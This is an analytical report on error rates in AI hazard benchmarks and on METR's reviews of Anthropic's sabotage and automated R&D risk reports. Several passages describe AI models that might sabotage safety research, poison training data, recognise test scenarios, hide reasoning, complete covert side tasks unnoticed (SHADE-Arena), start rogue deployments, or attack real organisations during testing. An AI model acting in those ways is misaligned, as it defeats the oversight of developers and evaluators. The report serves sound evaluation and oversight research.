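One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, and theory predicts it would be a solid. Some chemists doubt that it is unreactive enough to count as noble, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

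FutureHouse gives its 29% rate a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points, which looks too narrow. The usual formula requires about 580 questions for that precision, and the whole exam has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry. The figure is still possible, because checking a large share of a small set shrinks the margin. If the 3.7 points are instead a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 36%.

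The exam's makers responded with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. Several reviewers considered each question, and its author could reply to their objections. In the end, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When the makers instead counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between the two reviews therefore seems to come from the counting rule.

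The makers had reasons to prefer the lower figure. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions rest on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. So an answer that conflicts with the literature is not always wrong. But an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor standard for grading a machine, even if it is right. Both sides also had a stake in the result, since FutureHouse's own agents had to answer these questions and the makers were reviewing their own work.

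A third group, from the technology company Alibaba, has since reviewed the whole exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the rationale or the notation, so the 73% of questions that did not pass unchanged did not all have wrong answers. Among the biology and medicine questions in that 73%, 38% had invalid answers. If biology and medicine questions failed to pass unchanged about as often as the rest, roughly 28% of all biology and medicine answers were invalid, again near FutureHouse's figure.

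The exam's makers had tried to remove errors before and after its release. Before release, students from leading American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions. The makers then removed or revised questions with faults like those found in the sample, such as open-ended wording or reliance on rounded numbers, and audited another 200. They put the final rate of expert disagreement for the whole public set at 15.4%. After release, they paid people to report errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. The *Nature* paper added the targeted review and a promise of a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

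Many errors remained in February 2026, when Zhai and colleagues published their corrections. Seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the corrected exam. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Some of this gain may be circular, because the reviewers relied partly on models' answers to identify faulty questions.

### How a screen for difficulty collects wrong answers

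FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. If a contributor's official answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the software marks the model as wrong and passes the question as difficult. Suppose a hypothetical 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of these passed. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%. The error rate rises because the screen removes most of the questions with correct answers and none of those with wrong ones. The real numbers are messier, since contributors may have tried several versions of one question and reviewers later rejected many.

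Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Other researchers had relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set, so Guo could count the original errors. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. These figures imply that a screen keeping only those images would keep about a fifth of the mislabelled images and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

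The percentages probably don't transfer from photographs to chemistry questions, but Guo's comparison of released benchmarks suggests what can limit the errors that come from selecting for difficulty. ImageNet-A started with images that a classifier got wrong, and people then selected clear pictures of single objects. An annotator found wrong labels in only 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard dropped 2,280 doubtful images, yet 32% of its remaining images from ImageNet have no correct label. So selecting for difficulty does not always fill a benchmark with errors, but it makes careful checking much more important.

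### Error rates in other benchmarks

An outsider also needs a base rate for errors, because every large benchmark contains some. The table combines Guo's measurements of image sets with the estimates for Humanity's Last Exam. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals.

| Benchmark | What reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Label differs from the most common human answer | 0.8% |
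| ImageNet | Label matches nothing in the picture | 11.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after discussion | about 18% |
| The same subset | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with the literature | 29% |
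| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | No accepted label is correct | 32% |

*BenchMarker* (2026) describes an automated audit that found flaws in all 12 multiple-choice benchmarks it covered. The audit found that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were available online, and that 23% of those in SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, offered a shortcut to the answer. Removing badly written questions changed how the models ranked, but removing leaked questions or questions with shortcuts did not.

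Errors also occur in benchmarks that ask for longer work. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, reviewed 205 tasks from BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. Their agent made ordinary mistakes in some tasks. In others, the question omitted a requirement, the official solution did not match the question, or an external database had changed since the task was written.

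None of this gives a firm base rate for wrong answers in specialist text benchmarks. About one in ten is a reasonable working guess for a benchmark whose makers did not filter for questions that models got wrong, but the evidence for it is thin.

### When a flaw carries over

A flaw in a public benchmark is evidence about a private test only if the same cause is present in the private test. That cause may lie in who wrote the questions, what the writers gained, how others checked the questions, the subject, or the answer format. An outsider has to identify the cause, find out whether the private test shares it, and check whether anything in the private procedure would have removed the errors.

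The incentive and the review process look like the most important causes of the flaws in Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors were rewarded for questions the models got wrong, and reviewers were not required to confirm the answers. Subject probably mattered less, since disagreement was only somewhat higher in biology, chemistry and health than overall. Individual contributors mattered too, and the organisers treated a low acceptance rate as a warning sign about a contributor's other questions.

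The exam's makers also keep some questions private. These came through much the same process as the public ones, so they share nearly all the causes of error, but outsiders can't report mistakes in them. Their error rate is probably at least as high as that of the public questions before outsiders began reporting problems.

A private weapons test by the same organisations could be quite different. The exam's rules banned questions about weapons of mass destruction, so it doesn't show how they write questions on that subject. Salaried specialists writing a private test from a list of threats would also have no prize to win for questions that a model gets wrong.

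Often an outsider does not know whether the private test shares the cause and has to average over both possibilities. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong if the makers kept only questions that models failed, and 10% otherwise. If there is a 30% chance that they did so, the expected error rate is

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%

If the chance is 90%, the expected rate is 28%. So one fact about how the makers selected questions can matter more than knowing that the same organisation produced both tests.

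### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark can be used to test whether a flaw carries over from one benchmark to another just because they share authors. At least nine of the exam's 19 organisers also co-wrote *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced it.

Its questions are based on threats rather than on what models found hard. Academics and technical consultants mapped the stages of a biological, chemical or cyber attack and wrote four-option questions about knowledge close to each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two further experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish. The 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

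High scores suggest that WMDP contains fewer wrong answers than the exam does. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matches the official answer on 86% of WMDP's biology questions. A model seldom matches a wrong official answer unless it guesses, has memorised the answer or makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the question. If such cases are rare, at most about 14% of the official answers to these questions are wrong. Outsiders can apply the same reasoning to a private test whenever a developer publishes a high score on it.

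WMDP has a different fault. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested three models on WMDP's biology questions by showing them only the answer options, and dropped every question the models could still answer. Only 868 of the 1,273 questions remained, so nearly a third seem to give away their answers.

The screen used for Humanity's Last Exam would have removed many of these questions, because models answer them correctly. WMDP can't have used a strict screen of that kind, since a small model from its own period scored 65% on the biology questions. This difference in construction explains why the two benchmarks have different faults despite sharing so many authors. Giveaway options make a model look more capable than it is, while wrong official answers make it look less capable, which is the more dangerous error in a hazard test.

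The Virology Capabilities Test is harder to judge. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes the July 2026 version as 279 questions that virology experts developed and reviewed. Specialist authors and reviewers are a good sign, but Humanity's Last Exam had them too. It matters more whether the reviewers worked out the answers independently, and whether the makers chose questions because people found them hard or because models had failed them. Guo's effect would be a serious worry only if they chose questions that models had failed.

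The test's harder format requires every correct option, so a mistake about any option makes the official answer wrong. In a hypothetical question with five options and a 5% chance of a mistake on each, the chance that the official answer is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Careful review therefore matters more in this format than when each question has one correct option.

The experts' average of 22% on this test may mean that the questions are very hard, or that experts often disagree with the official answers. These explanations have opposite implications for a model that beats the experts, and we can't tell from the average which is right. It would help to know whether experts who chose a different answer changed their minds after seeing the official answer and its rationale.

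### Whether private tests get more care or less

Developers have a reason to take more care over private hazard tests than academics do over public benchmarks, because the results affect whether they can release a product. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, introduced in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is an example. OpenAI collected more than 100 laboratory protocols, had experts check them, and kept 52, with three questions on each. Twelve independent experts with doctorates then answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline. People who answer a question independently can expose a bad official answer that a reviewer who sees the rationale might accept.

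There is also reason to expect that private tests are checked less carefully. Humanity's Last Exam had already been through two sample audits, and its makers had acted on the results. That is probably more checking than many private tests receive, yet many errors remained. FutureHouse could find errors only because it could read the questions, and a private test may never be read by a critic motivated to look for them.

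Test errors that understate danger are likely to go uncorrected for longer than errors that overstate it. A developer whose model scores badly on a mathematics benchmark wants to know why, and may discover that the official answers are wrong. A low score on a weapons test favors releasing the model, so the developer has less reason to look for errors.

Neither argument justifies assuming that private tests are generally better or worse than public ones. Both are reasons to check whether people with no stake in the result have answered the questions without seeing the official answers.

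### Making private tests easier to judge

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content, mainly its questions and answers, private. They would publish its design, meaning the ability the test should measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board, which runs the SAT for American university applicants, already keeps current questions secret while publishing test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

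An outsider can apply the shared-cause test when a benchmark's design is public. Someone who knew that Humanity's Last Exam used prizes, a model screen and limited review could have predicted problems with its answers without seeing a question, though not the rate of 29%. But outsiders can't verify from the design alone whether the makers followed it, or whether any particular answer is right.

The proposal is unclear about whether to publish scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count the rules that turn answers into a final score as content, which they would keep private, but elsewhere they list scoring methods among the things to publish. For hazard tests, publishing the rules is better because it lets outsiders catch problems like the 125% threshold for Claude Opus 4.

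Private questions also need upkeep, because anyone who tests a model over the internet sends it the questions, which its developer can record. Test organisers can have conflicts of interest too. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, ranks models on private question sets and supplies training data to developers, so its clients' training material may resemble its tests.

Held-out questions, which a public benchmark's makers keep private, let outsiders check for memorisation. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public set. But the comparison can't reveal errors in the answer key when both sets come from the same process, and outsiders have to trust whoever runs the private set.

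WMDP used held-out questions to check whether public and hidden scores match, which is closer to an outsider's concern. It removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then tested two models on both sets. Each model scored about the same on the two sets, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from it. This is rare direct evidence that a public test can stand in for a hidden one, but its scope is narrow because the same people wrote both sets in the same format. With only 122 questions, a score near 65% also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

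An older proposal, *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), suggested publishing the questions along with a hash of each correct answer, so that outsiders could mark a model without seeing the correct answers. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from an answer but hard to reverse. To mark a model, an outsider hashes its answer in the same way and checks whether the codes match.

The most useful part of the scheme comes before publication. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers. An auditor sends only the questions to the other experts, who answer them and hash their answers. The auditor then drops every question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes don't match. This lets the auditor confirm that experts agree without learning any dangerous answers. Because the hashes are published, nobody can change the official answers after seeing a model's results without being noticed.

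Hashing works only for short answers with one possible wording, since even a different spelling produces a different code. The answers must also be hard to guess. At the slow setting Bricman describes, one processor core takes about a minute per hash. It could try 10,000 chemical names in a week, or all 32 combinations of five options in about half an hour. The method would therefore expose the answers to the Virology Capabilities Test almost at once, and it doesn't work for open-ended answers, such as advice about a failed experiment. The questions also stay public, which is unacceptable if they reveal what an attacker should be asking.

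Developers could adopt the agreement check without the hashing. A second expert would answer each private question without seeing the official answer, and the developer would publish how often the two matched. That percentage reveals nothing to an attacker, and the twelve experts' answers to TroubleshootingBench already contain most of the data needed to calculate it.

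## What METR found when AI developers showed it unpublished evidence

Since 2025, Anthropic and other developers have shown some of their private evidence to METR, an outside evaluator, and let it tell the public how much that evidence mattered. METR's reviews offer a rare chance to compare the public information about an AI system with the private evidence behind it. They mostly concern the risk that an AI system might act against its developer's wishes, rather than the risk of biological weapons.

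### The 2025 pilot

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research or poison its successors' training data.

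METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how, in August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, a copy with its proposed redactions, and a critique by its own staff. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that it had told METR about every surprising ability the model had. METR planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

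Anthropic got one of the answers wrong when it first said that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to write reasoning that looks more innocent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest. But model reports contain many short assurances of this kind, and usually nobody outside the company is in a position to ask for the details.

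An early draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version, written after Anthropic had revised its report, listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. METR agreed that the risk was low.

### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged them by four tests, which it used again in 2026:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
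- **Justification:** whether METR accepts the reason the developer gives in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

As worded, the last test covers only redacted passages that bear on METR's disagreements, but a passage can also matter because it is the reason METR agrees. In the pilot, Anthropic removed details of how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4, and of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR relied on these details when it accepted Anthropic's case, and it called them the only material redactions. It thought Anthropic was right to withhold them but asked for a summary. The published report then gave some details of the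 difference between the two models and said that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted these reasons with small corrections. It found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.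 The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

That is reassuring about five passages, but much of what Anthropic told METR had never been in the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions. The answers led it to drop three minor objections and reduce another from significant to minor, but they also raised new worries, including one about a faulty experiment. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published any of these answers. A statement that "the redactions were not material" covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed, so readers can't conclude from it that nothing important is missing.

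### Which objections needed private access

METR had two main objections to the Opus 4.6 report. One concerned the tests for dangerous goals, many of which were artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. METR expected the model could recognise such scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often it did or how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

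METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. It had not used strong elicitation, such as further training, to find out how well the model could hide its reasoning.

| Objection | Where the evidence for it was |
|---|---|
| The model may recognise artificial test scenarios | Anthropic's report |
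| A survey of 16 employees cannot reliably rule out dangerous abilities | Anthropic's report and system card |
| Anthropic names few long tasks that the model should fail | Anthropic's report |
| Dangerous goals could come from stages of training that Anthropic's argument leaves out | Anthropic's report |
| Known bad behaviour suggests that the tests missed more | Mostly published tests, plus METR's own unpublished ones |
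| Opus 4.6 differs too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring | Private details of training, plus METR's own measurements |
| One experiment had methodological problems | Anthropic's private answers |

METR rated eight of its objections as significant, its rating for objections that make a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's conclusion. None depends mainly on evidence that Anthropic kept private, and a skilled outsider with the report, the system card and a few published experiments could have raised nearly all of them. The last two objections in the table needed private information, and METR rated both as minor.

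In this case, the public text was enough to find the main weaknesses of the argument. Private access was more useful for clearing up small doubts. For example, Anthropic had said the model was poorly elicited on one test but had not given its score, and METR dropped its complaint once Anthropic confirmed the score was low. An outsider with only the public text would have kept that complaint. But this is only one report, and an unusually detailed one. METR's reviewers also wrote their list after seeing both versions, so they may have found the public weaknesses more easily than an outsider would.

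### A faulty experiment and some quiet weeks

The faulty experiment used SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had published a high score for Opus 4.6, but told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

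The size of that second change depends on how much the reviewer already knew about Anthropic's work. Suppose a reviewer expects 10% of a company's experiments to be faulty. If that estimate comes from seeing one faulty experiment in ten, another faulty one raises it to 2 in 11, or 18%. If it comes from seeing ten in a hundred, it rises to 11 in 101, or just under 11%. METR had read several of Anthropic's reports, so a slight change was reasonable. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the flaw should count for more if other experiments share its cause. METR did not say what the cause was, so outsiders cannot judge whether others share it.

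The direction of the error also matters, because it made the model look more dangerous than it was, and developers have the most reason to look for errors of that kind. If errors in both directions are equally common, and staff catch 80% of those that exaggerate danger but only 40% of those that hide it, then 20% of the first kind and 60% of the second remain, so three in four remaining errors hide danger. On the other hand, a company that finds its own mistake and tells a reviewer shows a good habit. METR's small adjustment may reflect both considerations.

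METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks after its release "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

How much a quiet start proves depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause a visible incident in its first weeks. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. If half of dangerous models would cause such an incident, a quiet start lowers the chance to about 2.6%. If only one in ten would, the chance falls only to about 4.5%.

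The more favourable figure probably applies better to abilities than to goals. Many people test a public model hard, so someone would probably notice and publicise a dramatic new skill. But a model hiding its goals would behave well in those same weeks, so good behaviour is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goals. Anthropic's overall assessment also covered its own internal use of the model, and outsiders might never hear of an incident there. In the summer of 2026, the company disclosed incidents in its own testing that it had at first failed to notice.

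Anyone could have made this inference without private access. It also came too late to support the decision to release the model. If the case for a model's safety rests partly on weeks of public use, the tests before release were weaker than the final verdict suggests. This evidence doesn't exist for models that a developer uses only internally.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In METR's next review, there was a wider gap between the truth of the conclusion and the strength of the argument for it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had a section on automated research and development. The fear is that a model that can do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous science, including the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low because the model could not replace even its entry-level researchers.

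Anthropic could no longer settle this with its automated tests, because Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so the answers could not show that the chance was very low. The survey's opening line described it as a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and a heading introduced abilities "that we don't expect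 to see". METR's own earlier trials had also shown that software developers are poor judges of AI's effect on their work.

The Opus 4.6 system card disclosed that five employees had at first answered differently. Three had called such a replacement likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them. But nobody followed up with the employees whose first answers implied low risk, so the follow-up could only lower the number who thought replacement was likely or already possible.

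METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR considered this inaccurate and thought Anthropic should have said that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

A single answer hardly changes what the survey shows. Even if all 16 had immediately said no and were a random sample of staff, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff saying yes (the upper end of a 95% interval). The mistake is more interesting as evidence of how Anthropic summarised its data. It made the result look cleaner and favoured the company, and no reader of the public report could have found it. After METR raised it, Anthropic was expected to correct the wording. METR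 published its reviews of both the original and the anticipated new version, and recommended the original review to readers. If it had published only the review of the new version, the public would have seen a corrected report and a mild review, with little trace of the error.

METR also objected to the argument itself, on two points that outsiders could have raised from the public text. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences without giving its reasons. It had also considered only full automation, although a model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction might still speed up progress enormously.

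METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anyone who read only METR's conclusion would have missed that Anthropic's report had not shown the risk to be very low.

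### Who controls the review

METR is most independent in its funding. It relies mainly on donations, has never taken funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from developers, in the form of tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) considers who controls the resources that an evaluation needs. It treats a grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR controls the money for its salaries but not all of its computing, and it has no control over its access to unreleased models.

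METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are weaker on scope because the company chose which claims METR judged. METR did not review the parts of the February report on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in those fields. Its agreement about automated research is therefore not evidence about Anthropic's tests in those fields, even though the same report covers both.

Developers' rights over the text have varied a great deal.

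| METR publication | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated R&D review, spring 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing |
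| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not block the report | METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
| Summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final wording |

A favourable review is still useful evidence when the developer could have vetoed its publication. Suppose that 90% of sound evaluations would earn a favourable review and 30% of unsound ones would. The likelihood ratio is 3 with or without a veto, because the veto doesn't change how often evaluations earn favourable reviews. Repeated reviews would weaken the evidence. If a developer could quietly commission three independent reviews and publish only a favourable one, it would have one to publish for 99.9% of sound evaluations and 66% of unsound ones, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

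There is no sign that Anthropic did this. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which helps because people would notice if an announced review never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and supervised AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to stop.

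None of the four companies had a right to approve the report, but each could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. Readers know that four companies finished the exercise, but not whether a fifth started it. Milgrom's argument about silence requires that the audience be able to detect withholding, since otherwise it cannot punish it.

METR also acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it needs good relations with companies. It said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly describes evaluators across the field as depending on the goodwill of the companies they assess. Financial auditors face a related pressure, and the evidence on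 its effects there is much better.

In all three reviews of Anthropic's reports listed above, METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion. That agreement is fairly weak evidence, because even a reviewer afraid of losing access would agree. Such a reviewer would be much less likely to write that the company's evidence was inadequate and that the company had miscounted a survey, particularly when the company could veto the text. METR's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its overall verdicts.

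### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions for this work in a standard called AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. A developer's veto and its right to edit a summary are both hard to reconcile with that control.

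SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published its own rules for following it. Unlike METR, it sometimes lets developers cover the cost of an assessment, but discloses this and never lets payment depend on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. Developers see a report in advance and may point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody can quote its findings out of context.

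Outsiders can see whether an evaluator disclosed its funding, described its access and made a statement about redactions, but not whether it softened a sentence to keep a company friendly. METR says that it contributed to AEF-1 too, so some of the evaluators who claim to meet the standard helped write it. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 covers whether a particular evaluation met the conditions and presupposes that the evaluator had access. It doesn't cover whether the evaluator could get that access again after publishing something the developer disliked.

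### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators a more secure position. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already have resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant.

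The main advantage of working inside the company is that evaluators can compare sources. They can read the developer's account of a safeguard, ask the people who run it, and test it themselves. In the 2025 pilot, METR had written answers and one interview. An evaluator working in the building can ask a second person and follow up on an odd answer the same day. Confidential data may also be safer, because evaluators can use company computers and leave the data where it is.

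Developers and evaluators would have to agree on seven things: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they alert about serious problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because a developer's systems change too quickly for a single visit to stay informative. Developers who decide when to invite evaluators may also choose times when they expect favourable results. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep control of the text. Developers could redact sensitive information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether any redaction was material. If management did not resolve a serious concern, evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body.

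Evaluators who work inside a company may grow friendly with the people they assess, or hope to work for them later. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may join the developer or a competitor, and having colleagues who work elsewhere periodically check the findings. These checks may be difficult, because the confidentiality policy METR described in February 2026 allows only the researchers directly involved to know the most sensitive information about unreleased models. Colleagues who work elsewhere may therefore not be allowed to see the evidence they would need to tell whether a finding had been softened.

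AI developers have only recently begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its internal system for monitoring AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a hacking incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The promises are voluntary, and the companies can still decide what they mean in practice.

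### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest assessment so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees to the work and took no payment. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

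METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Even with the unpublished evidence, METR had less information than employees have, because it lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

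The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were far heavier than those in the Opus 4.6 report. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's severe statement about these redactions makes its earlier, mild statement about Opus 4.6 more credible, because it shows that METR does not call all of Anthropic's redactions harmless. If a reviewer called every redaction harmless, its statements would have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they would provide no evidence either way.

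METR used the same access to check Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. The withheld wording mattered because public readers would have concluded that the speed-up was below two, when Anthropic wasn't sure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those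 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The limits on redaction that Charnock and colleagues propose would probably not have made much of this evidence public. Under those limits, a developer could not hide a result merely because it was embarrassing, but it could still withhold sensitive business information, which includes most of the best evidence about how a company makes progress so quickly.

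Readers seem to have accepted METR's estimate anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Relying on a reviewer works best when the hidden evidence is clear enough that any competent person would reach the same verdict. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently if they had been able to see it.

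## The 2026 hacking incidents and what they showed about earlier safety testing

Developers chose to show METR private evidence. In the summer of 2026, however, outsiders learned about confidential tests because AI agents being tested had attacked real organisations and the testers had to explain what had happened.

### What happened

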